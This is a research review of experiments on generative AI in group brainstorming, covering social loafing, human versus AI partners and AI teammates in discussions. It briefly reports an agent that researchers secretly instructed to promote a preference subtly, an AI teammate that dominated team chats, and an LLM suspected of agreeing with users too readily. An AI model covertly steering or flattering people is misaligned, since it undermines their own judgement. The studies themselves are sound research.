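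| Feasibility (1–7) | 4.59 | 4.32 |
| Own effort, as people rated it (1–7) | 5.67 | 5.03 |
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.97 | 5.10 |

Only the first difference, in bold, was statistically significant. People in groups without AI wrote more than twice as many ideas as people in groups with AI, but these figures leave out the AI's ideas. In groups with AI, people wrote an average of 39.7% of the ideas on the list, which suggests a total of roughly 20 ideas. By that estimate, the complete lists were slightly longer with AI.

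Kamada and colleagues had two raters score the ideas that people wrote, and neither rater knew which condition an idea came from. Average quality did not differ significantly between conditions. The raters didn't score the AI's ideas, so we can't tell whether the best idea on the full list was better or worse with AI. People in the groups with AI wrote fewer ideas, so we would expect the best of those ideas to be weaker, but the AI's dozen or so suggestions may have made up for that.

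Participants said they tried a little less hard with the AI, although a difference of this size could arise by chance about 7% of the time. The correlation between people's ratings of their own effort and the ratings of others' effort fell from 0.61 in the round without AI to 0.19 in the round with it. Kamada and colleagues think that people relied on the AI and loafed, and that the group setting may have made this worse. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can raise problems or ask for help without being rejected, hardly changed. It was already fairly high, perhaps because everyone was anonymous.

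Every group worked without AI first and with it second, so tiredness or boredom could also account for some of the fall. The researchers swapped the topics between groups but not the order. A later round also suggests that the drop was less severe than it looks. When the participants worked in groups with AI again, now on ways to attract more people to a park or a library, they wrote 4.3 ideas each, or about 13 per group, which is still below 17.4 but well above 8.1. Groups with AI also differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.1 around their average of 8.1, so some must have written very few ideas and others many.

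### Better finished work

Teams often have to hand in a finished piece of work rather than a list of ideas. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024) describes a much larger experiment on this at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The researchers published their plan before starting, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They randomly assigned 435 professionals and students to 122 teams of three to five people. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT account running GPT-4, and in others each member had an account.

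Every team wrote a series of articles on job hunting for students and a digital strategy for a traditional chain of shops. Six online judges, who didn't know which teams had used AI, rated each piece from 1 to 10. Overall quality averaged 5.59 for teams without AI, 5.99 for teams that shared one AI, and 5.97 for teams whose members each had their own. Teams with AI also scored higher for novelty and usefulness, though the evidence for usefulness was weaker. They were more confident and satisfied but didn't finish faster.

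The gain in quality was modest. Having AI explained about 4% of the variation in quality scores, whereas Li and colleagues cite studies of individuals in which it explained 20% to 60% of the variation in productivity. Li and colleagues didn't count ideas or record who contributed each one. The AI teams may have had better ideas, or they may have written up similar ideas more fully. Terwiesch and colleagues found some evidence against the second explanation, because rewriting people's product ideas in GPT-4's style didn't make customers much more likely to want them. But those ideas were short pitches, and polish may matter more in a series of articles.

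Giving each team member an AI changed the spread of the results more than the average. Teams whose members each had an AI were more likely to do either very well or very badly than teams that shared one. For a single team, that means more risk with no gain on average. A company that gives many teams the same problem and uses only the best answer might welcome the wider spread, for the same reason that variation helps a list of ideas.

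Among the teams with one AI each, those in which one or two people wrote most of the text sent to the AI did better than those that split the prompting evenly. Li and colleagues conclude that a team may benefit from an "AI specialist". But the teams decided who would do the prompting, so good organisation may explain both how they divided the work and why their articles were better. To find out whether specialists help, researchers would have to appoint them at random.

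### Is it the group or the AI?

*Group-AI Collaboration Enhances Creativity Performance* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 university students working on an open-ended science task in a group with AI, alone with AI, and in a group without AI. The groups with AI produced the most useful, original and highest-quality work, which suggests that working together added something beyond access to AI. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to how these groups explored possibilities with the AI and then chose carefully from its ideas and each other's. This is plausible, but the evidence is a statistical analysis of what students chose to do, and those who chose carefully may have been more able anyway.

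Li and colleagues also had 139 people do the study's two writing tasks alone with GPT-4. They averaged 5.22 for quality, below even the teams without AI, but finished much sooner. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, the gap between lone AI users and unaided teams was no longer significant, while teams with AI stayed ahead. The lone users were in a separate, later experiment, so people weren't randomly assigned to work alone or in a team. In a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, which *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* cites, individuals with AI matched unaided teams.

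Kamada and colleagues found a trade-off in the last two rounds of their experiment. People wrote more ideas alone with the AI (6.6 each) than in a group with it (4.3 each), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Raters judged the groups' ideas more original (3.94 against 3.19 out of 7), more detailed and better at combining different fields. The group round always came first, so people may have been getting tired by the time they worked alone.

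These comparisons favor groups more than the one that undermined Osborn's claim, because they don't pool the ideas of people working alone. In Kamada and colleagues' experiment, three people working alone with AI would together have written about 20 ideas, including repeats, while a group of three wrote about 13. There might have been many repeats, since the ideas of people who worked alone were somewhat more alike, but nobody counted them. Li and colleagues also compared each team with only one person. Both experiments therefore show that a group with AI can do better work than one person with AI, but not that it does better than the same people using AI separately.

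### Why the results differ

One reason is that the tasks differed. In Kamada and colleagues' chat sessions, an idea took a sentence or two, so the AI's ideas could directly replace those that people would have written. The teams in Li and colleagues' experiment had to produce long documents, so they still had plenty to do after the AI had answered, such as choosing, checking and fitting the parts together. In the Chinese study *AI观点发散性对团体创造表现的影响及其认知神经机制*, Zhou, Qiao and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when an AI offers a group more varied viewpoints. They likewise conclude that the effect depends on how constrained the task is and how the group selects and reworks what the AI provides.

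The way the AI takes part also matters. In *Designing AI for team ideation* (2025), 52 students worked in pairs with an AI as a third team member. An AI that offered a broad range of ideas helped the pairs diverge and made their solutions more feasible. An AI that explored ideas in depth brought each pair's ideas closer together and made their solutions more complete. Two experiments that add AI to a group may therefore be testing quite different kinds of participation.

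Groups also differ in when and how they use AI. In Govers and colleagues' workshops, where teams mostly asked the AI late, people wrote about as much with it as without it. In Kamada and colleagues' study, people could ask as often as they liked from the first minute, and their own contributions halved. Timing may explain part of this difference, since *Too Late to Prune* shows that AI raised the quality of teams' final proposals only when they had it before choosing among their ideas. But the workshops also used structured methods, had no such tight limit, and differed in many other ways.

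These experiments used GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which are all far weaker than the models available at the end of 2026. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1, and found that several AI agents working together were more creative than human teams. Larger teams did worse than smaller ones, whether their members were people or AI agents. Better models should improve the ideas a group gets from the AI. There is less reason to expect them to make people contribute more, and members may leave even more of the work to an AI that they know is better than they are.

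Finally, the studies used different judges. Kamada and colleagues used two 25-year-old men, Li and colleagues used six online judges for each piece of work, and Shaer and colleagues had students rate their own teams' ideas. LLM judges can favour long text and their own writing. GPT-3's ideas in the brainwriting session were longer than the students', at 21 words against 17 on average, which may have helped them when GPT-4 did the scoring. Newer models aren't necessarily reliable judges either. In *Too Late to Prune*, ratings from a panel of ten models showed that access to AI helped teams, but not the disadvantage of getting it late, which human experts had seen.

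Kamada and colleagues found that AI left the quality of people's ideas unchanged, but with eight groups on each side, they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations. Their result is therefore compatible with a gain or loss as large as the improvement of roughly 0.4 standard deviations that Li and colleagues found.

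## Can an AI replace a human partner?

Most of the experiments above added an LLM to a group without removing anyone. Other researchers have replaced a person with an LLM, and their results seem to conflict. At one large company, a person with AI did about as well as two colleagues working together. In several psychology experiments, two people came up with more varied or more original ideas than one person with a chatbot.

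### A colleague or an LLM at Procter & Gamble

The best evidence that an LLM can stand in for a colleague comes from the field experiment at Procter & Gamble, which *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports in full. In mid-2024, 791 employees, who had been at the company for about eleven years on average, each spent a day in an online workshop on real problems from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, for example for a new product or its packaging, then developed one into a proposal. The leaders of their business unit would see the best proposals.

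The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one member from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side, because the company usually starts new products with small teams like these. The AI tool was built on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July workshop, and everyone who had it got an hour's training in prompting. Experts in business and technology rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how.

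The table gives quality and emotions as differences, in standard deviations, from people who worked alone without AI. Bold marks a statistically significant difference from that group.

| | Quality | In the top 10% | Length (words) | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI (154 people) | 0 | 6% | 381 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair, no AI (115 pairs) | **+0.24** | 10% | 412 | **+0.27** | +0.14 |
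| Alone, with AI (155 people) | **+0.37** | 8% | **886** | **+0.46** | **−0.23** |
| Pair, with AI (126 pairs) | **+0.39** | **15%** | **925** | **+0.64** | **−0.24** |

Working with a colleague improved quality by 0.24 standard deviations and working with AI improved it by 0.37, so a person alone with AI did at least as well, on average, as an unaided pair. This doesn't prove the two are equal, because judging by the published standard errors, the person with AI could do anywhere from about 0.1 standard deviations worse than the pair to 0.35 better.

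Pairs gained less from AI than lone workers did. The quality of their work rose by about 0.15, which could easily be chance, and they ended up level with lone AI users. Because pairs got only about 40% of the benefit that lone workers got, the researchers suggest that the other 60% comes from AI doing what a colleague would have done. They call this split indicative, and it is shaky because the difference between the two gains could also be chance.

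### The best proposals

About 19 of the 126 pairs with AI had a proposal in the top tenth, compared with 9 of the 154 people who worked alone without it. The researchers take this as a sign that AI and teamwork combine well when a company wants a breakthrough. But the pairs' lead over people working alone with AI narrowly missed statistical significance, and their lead over pairs without AI was well short of it.

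A pair also takes up two people's time. If two people each worked alone with AI, each would have about an 8% chance of reaching the top tenth, so at least one would do so about 15% of the time. Pairs with AI reached it at the same rate. This calculation assumes that the two people's results are independent and that the company can tell which proposal is better. The same comparison with a nominal group undermined Osborn's claim, and here too it shows no clear advantage for working together.

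AI helped most at the start. The five initial ideas were better on average when people had AI, and the gap between each person's or pair's best and worst idea stayed about the same. But people with AI were worse at choosing. Unaided pairs picked their best idea about half the time and AI users about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for picking at random. The researchers suspect that the LLM agreed with people too readily, or that people know an idea less well when they didn't think of it themselves, but they tested neither explanation. AI users still went forward with better ideas, because they had better ones to choose from. They were also less confident, and 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth.

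The AI proposals were more than twice as long, so their length or polish might have impressed the judges. Among people without AI, longer proposals didn't get higher marks, which is some evidence against an effect of length. But those proposals averaged about 400 words, so they are weak evidence of how judges react to proposals of 900 words. The improvement in the initial ideas is better evidence that the substance improved.

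The people's contribution is less clear. Many took more than three-quarters of the sentences in their proposals almost word for word from the AI, while others took none. The study had no AI-only condition, so we don't know how the AI would have done without people.

### Borrowed expertise and better moods

People form teams partly to combine different kinds of knowledge. The judges also rated how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. When people worked alone without AI, R&D staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff more market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Pairs without AI tended to produce proposals that were either clearly technical or clearly commercial, probably because one partner had prevailed, while proposals from pairs with AI were more often in between.

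AI also helped people who rarely develop new products. Without it, pairs of them did no better than individuals. Those who worked alone with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations above the baseline, about the same as unaided pairs that included someone experienced (0.31). These figures come from part of the sample, so they are less precise than the main results, but they suggest that an LLM can supply some of the general knowledge a person would otherwise get from a colleague.

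People with AI also reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the task than people without it, and a fall in anxiety, frustration and distress. People working alone with AI gained at least as much in positive feeling as people working with a colleague. For pairs with AI, the fall in negative feelings was no longer significant after adjusting for people's backgrounds.

The employees had signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so those who didn't get to use it may have been disappointed, which alone would make the others look happier. A single day also can't show how people feel after months of working with an LLM instead of a colleague. The researchers add that some disagreement is useful, so a smoother session isn't necessarily more creative.

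### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers one company, one kind of task and one day. Most partners hardly knew each other and met only online, so members of an established team might help each other more. Every pair came from two different departments, and the experiment didn't test pairs with the same expertise or larger groups. Procter & Gamble had given money to an AI institute at Harvard Business School, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant to the company, though the researchers registered their plans for measuring quality and expertise in advance.

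Most participants also had little practice with AI. They would probably gain more from it with more practice and a newer model, but we can't infer from that whether a human partner would still add anything.

### Pairs of people against people with a chatbot

In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Lai, Beaty and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI partners on laboratory-style tasks. They randomly assigned 208 people to 68 human pairs and 72 pairs of one person and GPT-4o. Each pair wrote short stories and did the alternate uses task, a standard creativity test in which people think of unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Partners took turns so that each would contribute about equally.

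In McAuliffe's *Q&A* (2026), an interview on Penn State University's website, Lai and Beaty say that human pairs listed about 10 uses per object and human-AI pairs about 12. The AI's ideas were about 13 words long and the people's about three. The human-AI pairs seemed more original at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the length of the ideas.

Human pairs produced more varied ideas than human-AI pairs, and the gap widened during the session. People's own ideas were also more varied when their partner was human. Lai thinks they may have been less engaged when working with the AI, though the researchers offer this only as one interpretation. Beaty adds that people draw on their own odd experiences, while an LLM learns to produce what is likely to come next. Suppose Tom and Rosa are listing uses for a library trolley. Tom once pushed his nephew around on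 one, and Rosa used to sell plants at a market. An LLM has been trained on text about both activities, but is less likely to mention them.

Correcting originality scores for length is sensible, since a score that rises with word count is clearly unreliable. But some of the extra words may have described something original, and the correction would remove credit for that too. The diversity result is more convincing, because the human pairs' ideas were more diverse even though they had fewer of them and used fewer words.

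The growing lead is consistent with research of a different design, described by Rice Business, in which people suggested creative solutions to problems such as climate change over ten rounds. Those working alone became more creative as the rounds went on, while those using an AI chatbot levelled off. A ten-minute comparison may therefore overstate how well the AI would do over a longer session.

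An earlier experiment by Tang, Hofreiter and colleagues also tested internet search. Dolan (2025) reports in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* that they assigned 202 students in Germany, mostly in business subjects, to work with another student, Google or ChatGPT. The students found unusual uses for trousers and a fork, and imagined the consequences of a world without food. Human judges rated the human pairs' ideas as more original and clever than the other groups' ideas on all three tasks. The ideas of students who used ChatGPT were no better than those of students who used Google.

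An automated scoring program put the ChatGPT users ahead instead, but it favoured long answers, and their lead vanished when the researchers corrected for this. People who worked in human pairs were also the only ones to finish more confident in their own creativity. Students who used ChatGPT tended to credit it with most of the work, while students who used Google credited themselves.

The human pairs' advantage disappeared in the last task, where the groups did about equally well. Students chose the most serious consequence from their earlier list and looked for a creative and useful solution to it. This task is more like the one at Procter & Gamble, where people also had to pick an idea and make it work.

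### An AI that keeps to one short idea

If much of the apparent difference between human and AI partners comes from the AI's long answers, the difference should shrink when the AI has to be brief. *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 62 students at the University of Illinois. Each student had three four-minute sessions in random order, one with another student, one with GPT-4 and one with only a fixed list of 16 ideas to read. The instructions limited GPT-4 to one idea per turn, in a single sentence with no preamble. After each session, students picked the best uses that the chat had inspired, and online raters scored their originality from 1 to 5.

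Students did about equally well with an AI partner and a human one. The average difference was 0.11 points, and the researchers could rule out a difference larger than about a third of a point, but not a modest advantage for either partner. They measured only the uses that students selected, so the result doesn't contradict Lai and colleagues' finding about the variety of everything a pair said.

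Motivation seemed to matter. Students who scored low on a questionnaire about how hard they pursue goals came up with ideas that were less original after working with another student than after reading the list. Students who scored high did better with GPT-4 than with the list. Hemmatian and colleagues suspect that less driven students left the thinking to their human partners, and that strict turn-taking with GPT-4 made it harder to do so. That would be social loafing again, but a pilot of 62 people split into subgroups is only weak evidence for it.

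### Pairs made only of AI

Some researchers have replaced both people with AI. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, compared pairs of GPT-4 agents with 102 pairs of people from a British university's volunteer pool. The researchers asked the pairs for solutions of 50 to 100 words to three problems: poor food in a staff cafeteria, disruptive staff parties and society's waste of water.

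In one type of AI pair, one agent wrote a solution and the other criticised it and gave it a mark out of 10. The writer then revised it until the critic gave full marks, which took about four exchanges. In the other type, both agents criticised and revised. A single GPT-4 agent that wrote only one answer was a further comparison. The human pairs discussed the problems freely in an online chatroom.

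Trained human judges rated both types of AI pair more creative and more novel than the human pairs on all three problems. The single agent also beat the human pairs on the two workplace problems but tied with them on the water problem. Results for usefulness were mixed, although the pairs with separate writers and critics were clearly ahead on the water problem.

The AI pairs had several rounds of revision and the single agent had one attempt, so their lead doesn't prove that an AI needs a partner. A single agent that repeatedly criticised its own work might have done as well. The human pairs were probably not at their best either, since they were strangers paid £7 to solve all three problems in a 40-minute session by typing to each other. Still, the result shows that a person isn't always needed to get a good short answer from GPT-4. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*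 supports the same conclusion with somewhat newer models.

### Groups that mix people and AI

On other tasks, groups that mix people and AI have done better than groups of only people or only AI. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had people and AI look for a hidden word, such as "compass". A computer scored every guess by how close its meaning was to that of the hidden word. In each of a game's ten rounds, one player made ten guesses and passed the best one to the next player.

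The researchers recruited 503 people in the United States. Some relays had ten different people, some had one person playing every round, and some used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. In the mixed relays, the researchers randomly assigned each round to a person or Gemini and did not tell the people that an AI might be involved.

The best guess in each round averaged 87.8 in mixed relays and 65.3 in AI-only relays, with both kinds of human game in between. Gemini nearly always stayed close to the word it received, even when that word was a poor clue, which amounts to fixation. People made bigger jumps when the clue was poor. In games where one person played every round, 86% of guesses were different words, compared with 58% in mixed relays and 37% in AI-only relays.

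In the mixed relays, people scored about as well as they did in relays with only people, while Gemini scored much better than in relays with only AI (*d* = 0.62). The benefit therefore came mainly from giving the AI better starting points. Part of it may come from mixing any two kinds of player, since relays that combined Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 72.8, higher than relays with either model alone. But those relays still scored well below the ones that mixed people and AI.

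The task is very different from brainstorming because it has a right answer, players couldn't talk, and each saw only one word from the previous player. The human-only relays also caught up by the ninth and tenth rounds, so the AI sped up the search but didn't clearly improve the final results.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people and AI passed stories along networks. The AI-only networks began with more creative and diverse stories, but over successive generations the mixed networks overtook them in diversity. People carried forward parts of the stories they received, while the AI kept little of them.

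### Why the answers differ

One reason is that a partner helps in different ways in different tasks. At Procter & Gamble, a commercial employee needed to know roughly what was technically possible, and GPT-4 could provide much of that information. Thinking of uses for a fork takes no expertise, so a partner helps by remembering different things. Experiments by Lai and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues both found that people were better at this than AI.

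Whether an AI or a human is the better partner can depend on which part of a project matters more. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with another person or with an AI agent. The human-AI teams made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, but the all-human teams produced better images. When the ads ran, better text brought more clicks, and better images lowered the cost per click.

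The results also depend on what the researchers measured. The experts at Procter & Gamble found the AI users' proposals both better and more novel, but they judged each finished proposal separately, whereas Lai and colleagues compared all of a pair's ideas with each other. The experts' scores therefore couldn't show that the proposals written with AI were more alike than the others.

Researchers also disagree about whose ideas to count. The Procter & Gamble judges scored the final document, including every sentence the AI had written. Lai and colleagues assessed both the pair's ideas and the person's own, which became less varied with an AI partner. The person's own ideas will matter more to a teacher who wants students to practise having ideas than to a company that needs a proposal.

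Finally, the AI took part in different ways. At Procter & Gamble, people could ask it for ideas, feedback or a full draft whenever they wanted. In the alternate uses experiments by Lai and Hemmatian and their colleagues, it had to take turns with a person. Taking turns makes the comparison with a human partner fair, but it rules out much of what an LLM does best, such as listing fifty uses at once or revising an idea several times. We therefore learn much more from these experiments about how good an LLM is as a conversational partner than about how good it is as a tool.

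This suggests that the librarians should choose a partner to suit the job. If Rosa has to write one funding proposal and knows little about budgets, an LLM can probably do much of what a colleague would. If she wants a wide range of unusual ideas for teenagers, she should probably ask Tom, Imran and Lena first. She could also have them each list ideas separately and then pool the lists. Neither Lai and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues included pooled lists as a comparison.

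## What does the AI do to the other members' contributions?

When Kamada and colleagues let small chat groups ask an AI for ideas, people wrote fewer than half as many of their own. Reading the AI's ideas may have interrupted their thinking, or they may have left the work to the AI. People might also stop responding to each other. A group can avoid interruptions by changing when the AI's ideas appear, but that won't help if people are leaving the work to the AI.

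### An AI that posts ideas on the group's board

La Scala and colleagues tested their AI "peer" with 96 students in an information systems course at a Swiss university, who worked in 23 groups of up to five. Each group was designing a digital product to address one of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and had chosen its own problem days before. For about 15 minutes, the students typed anonymous ideas of up to 200 characters onto a shared online board, and they could also talk.

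In live groups, each idea appeared on everyone's screen at once. In the other groups, people worked in rounds and saw the group's new ideas only when the next round began. Some groups of each kind had the GPT-4o peer. It added one labelled idea for every three from the students in live groups, and two per round in the other groups.

The AI's ideas averaged 0.64 for originality on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students' ideas averaged 0.44, a gap of more than one standard deviation. If original ideas inspire people, students with the AI peer should have done better. The table shows the AI peer's effect sizes on the students' own ideas. The brackets give the range that has a 94% chance of containing the true effect, according to the researchers' analysis.

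| Effect of the AI peer on students' own ideas | Live | In rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (ideas per student) | **−0.61** (−1.22 to −0.07) | 0.16 (−0.37 to 0.67) |
| Originality | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.10) | −0.24 (−0.51 to 0.01) |
| Length | 0.05 (−0.19 to 0.30) | −0.01 (−0.26 to 0.26) |

In live groups, students wrote fewer ideas when the AI was there. In rounds, they wrote about as many with or without it. Their ideas in rounds were slightly less original with the AI, though the range for that effect just reaches zero. The AI made no difference to how long their ideas were.

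The students still rated the software as more enjoyable and more useful when it included the AI. The researchers take the usefulness rating as a sign that the students liked more than its novelty. But people also like brainstorming aloud, so a good rating is weak evidence of how much they contributed.

### Interruption or loafing?

La Scala and colleagues suspect that production blocking caused the drop in fluency in live groups. The AI's ideas appeared on the board while students were still thinking, and reading them may have made students lose their own ideas. Students who worked in rounds had time to think undisturbed, and the AI did not reduce their fluency.

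However, students in live groups without AI also saw new ideas from their teammates appear all the time, and they wrote the most. The AI gave live groups about a third more to read, and the labels may have drawn attention to it, so an interruption is still plausible. But students may equally have felt that the board was filling up well without them. The experiment didn't measure attention or effort, so it can't separate the two explanations.

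The researchers suggest that social loafing explains the drop in the groups that worked in rounds, because people may leave more of the work to an AI that seems good at it. This explanation fits the data less well. Students who were trying less would probably have written fewer or shorter ideas, and these students did neither. They may instead have stayed close to the AI's suggestions (fixation), or the drop may be due to chance.

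The design also makes it hard to be sure that the AI caused the difference in fluency. Each of the four conditions had its own classroom and facilitator, and students in the live room without AI wrote far more ideas than students in any other room. That room is the baseline for two large effects, the AI's effect in live groups and the effect of working in rounds without AI (fluency 0.79 standard deviations lower than working live). If that room had a livelier facilitator, easier problems or better-prepared groups, both effects could appear even if neither the AI nor the rounds caused them.

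The researchers also analysed fluency student by student and originality idea by idea, because they had too few groups to compare whole groups reliably. As in Govers and colleagues' workshops, this makes the results look more certain than they are. By a rough calculation, a correlation of only about 0.1 between members of the same group would widen the range of estimates for the live groups' drop in fluency enough to include zero. Kamada and colleagues also found a drop, in a quite different setting, which makes the result more believable, but neither experiment is strong evidence alone.

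### Relying on the AI instead of on each other

Filatova and Victorino (2026), in *Enhancing Creativity and Collaboration in Data Science*, asked people directly about loafing. In spring 2024, they gave 40 data science students ten minutes to suggest how universities could help society become more sustainable. Twenty students worked alone and twenty in groups of five. Half of each set had ChatGPT, and the other half worked without AI. In a pilot session, the group had largely ignored the laptop running ChatGPT, so in the real sessions the groups had to use it after the first five minutes.

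Afterwards, the ten students in the groups with ChatGPT reported free-riding on the AI more than on their teammates (*d* = 0.82). Filatova and Victorino conclude that AI increases free-riding, but this result compares two answers from the same ten people, so it doesn't test their prediction that groups with AI would free-ride more than groups without it. Free-riding on teammates did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group, and if anything it was higher without AI. Students with ChatGPT may therefore have relied on the AI instead of on each other, without doing less overall.

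The result also comes from one of about 30 significance tests in the paper. With that many tests, one or two would fall below the usual threshold by chance, and this one did so narrowly (*p* = 0.042). The analysis uses students' self-reports rather than the number of ideas they wrote.

Still, one student said that knowing ChatGPT was coming "made me reluctant to put effort and start thinking on my own". If others feel the same, people may contribute less even before they use the AI. But the groups with ChatGPT rated their ability to generate many ideas higher after the session than before it.

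### A teammate that talks too much

People can also contribute as much as before but respond less to each other. Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), using a decision task rather than idea generation. About 80 undergraduates discussed by text chat whether to send rescuers up a mountain to a climber stranded in a storm. Partway through the 18-minute discussion, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

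Sixteen teams had two students and an AI, and 17 teams had three students. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and played a team member called "Clever Lamarr". The researchers used software to compare each message with earlier ones and estimate how much people took up what others said.

SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports that the AI took the largest part in the conversation in all 16 teams that included one, but its messages carried less new information than the students' did. Compared with students in all-human teams, students in these teams took up less of what others said (a score of 0.065 against 0.098), and others took up less of what they said (0.068 against 0.099). Each student also wrote less, although there was one fewer person to compete with for space. What they wrote was about as new and as dense in meaning as in all-human teams.

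The students with an AI teammate also felt a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), though this difference was borderline after the researchers corrected for running many tests. They were less likely to feel that everyone had an equal voice, and that difference was clearer. Neither gap widened during the chat, so the researchers think the AI's effect was immediate.

The teams with AI also differed from the others in size, with only two people each. Graffius (2026) points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that group size alone changes how people take part. A better test would compare three students with the AI to three students without it.

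In teams where the AI did more of the talking, students felt less valued (a correlation of −0.52). With 16 teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8. We also don't know whether the AI's talking caused this. Two students who have little to say to each other leave more of the chat to the AI, and they may feel less valued for the same reason. Graffius notes that the researchers didn't vary how much the AI talked. They also tested only one AI, with a weak model and a fixed personality, so a quieter or better-informed one might do less harm.

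The study is relevant to group idea generation even though its participants weren't generating ideas. People who brainstorm together can do better than the same people working alone only if they use each other's ideas. If an AI makes them do this less, the group loses its main advantage. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, Choi et al. (2025) also found that GPT-4 teammates came to dominate, in that case by steering the group's thinking.

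The same laboratory's *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams through five weekly sessions with an AI teammate. Students rated the AI low on helpfulness, but their ratings of how well the team worked together improved. The AI may not have caused this improvement, since teams often get on better as they get to know each other. Still, the result suggests that the discomfort of one 18-minute chat need not last.

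### A seat at the table or a private room

How much an AI dominates may depend on where the software puts it. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, asked 18 pairs of people who already knew each other to hold three discussions by video call. An agent called Lisa, which ran on GPT-4o and spoke aloud, took part in three ways:

- **At the table:** it appeared alongside the two people and could speak when the conversation paused.
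- **At the edge:** it was smaller and could only raise its hand until someone invited it in.
- **In private rooms:** each person could leave the call to consult it alone, and it couldn't hear the main discussion.

The pairs acted as consultants to a school. They thought up pizzas for its annual celebration, planned a course on global citizenship and ranked facilities for a school on Mars, so only the first task was open-ended brainstorming. The researchers gave one member of each pair a mild preference and the other a strong one. They also gave the agent a preference to promote subtly, and didn't tell the participants.

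When the agent was at the table or in private rooms, it supplied more of the new ideas, and the people mostly developed them. When it waited at the edge, pairs often came up with their own ideas first, and the agent reworked those. This difference is probably the study's most useful finding for idea sessions. But once pairs invited the agent in, most left it at the table even when it annoyed them, partly because they would have had to discuss sending it away.

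People with strong preferences reported the least loafing when the agent was at the table. Those with mild preferences showed no significant difference. The evidence is weak. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.046 for the overall difference, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The text and a chart caption also give different accounts of how much people loafed when the agent was at the edge. Every pair had the agent, so the study can't show how much loafing the agent caused.

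The recordings show more about how people treated each other. When the agent was in the shared call, people were polite to it and invited it to speak during lulls, which gave it more chances to push its own view. But when one person disagreed with it, the other often joined in, and when it sided with one of them, that person sometimes spoke up for the other.

Private rooms made pairs more competitive. In one pair, one person asked the agent how to win their partner over, while the partner asked it for an argument that would "destroy" the first person's reasoning. People also noticed the agent's influence less. One pair agreed to focus on cultural experiences, but after consulting the agent separately, they came back talking about trade, which shaped the rest of their discussion.

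### Separate assistants, separate conversations

Members of many teams work as if in private rooms all the time, because each has an AI assistant open. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, twelve Microsoft researchers in three teams of four had 100 minutes to produce a scientific paper, with whatever help they wanted from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot.

Observers logged 33 uses of AI. They saw a team accept the output in one case and modify it in five. For the other 27 they recorded no decision, perhaps because people had decided privately or because the observers couldn't keep up. Claude's summary of one team's hypothesis was full of acronyms that the members couldn't follow. In another team, one person used their own judgement to combine everybody's results. A participant called AI "a multiplier for personal work, not team work".

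Every team used AI and had only 100 minutes to write a paper. Four rushed people who divided up the work without AI might also have lost track of each other. The sprint therefore shows how private sessions could leave teammates with different understandings, but not how often they do.

*DuoSketch* (Shi, Quek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve pairs in Singapore who sat side by side and designed a portable product for commuters. They shared a digital canvas and a live transcript of their conversation, but each person had a separate chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A chatbot had only what its own user had sent it, so its next suggestion could leave out changes the pair had agreed on. Pairs had to explain what their sketches meant, pass on decisions and rework the AI's proposals to fit the shared design.

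The librarians could easily run into the same problem. If Rosa and Tom agree to drop the gaming evening but only Rosa tells her LLM, Tom's LLM will keep planning one, and its text may end up in their proposal without Rosa having read it. Shi and colleagues didn't compare separate chatbots with a shared one, so we don't know how much of this work a shared AI would save.

### Which arrangements reduced the losses?

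Working in rounds didn't recover the ideas that live groups lost with the AI. The AI didn't reduce fluency in rounds, but students who worked that way without AI already wrote fewer ideas than those who worked live. With the AI, the two arrangements came out about equal (*d* = −0.04). The clearer benefit of rounds was that students built on each other's ideas more, with an average of 0.43 ideas added directly to each one, compared with 0.13 in live groups. Rounds may be better for developing ideas than for producing a long list.

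Letting people start without the AI has more support. Pairs in Johnson and colleagues' study produced more of the ideas themselves when the agent waited at the edge, and the AI didn't reduce people's own output in Govers and colleagues' workshops, where teams mostly asked for help late. Neither study randomly assigned some groups to start alone and others to start with the AI, so the advice is sensible but unproven. Groups may also need a rule for when to dismiss the AI, since pairs found doing so awkward.

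Keeping the AI's contributions visible to everyone helped pairs question the AI together and look out for each other. Making the AI speak less may also help, though this is untested. In La Scala and colleagues' live groups, people wrote less even when the AI was limited to one idea for every three of theirs, so a simple quota may not be enough.

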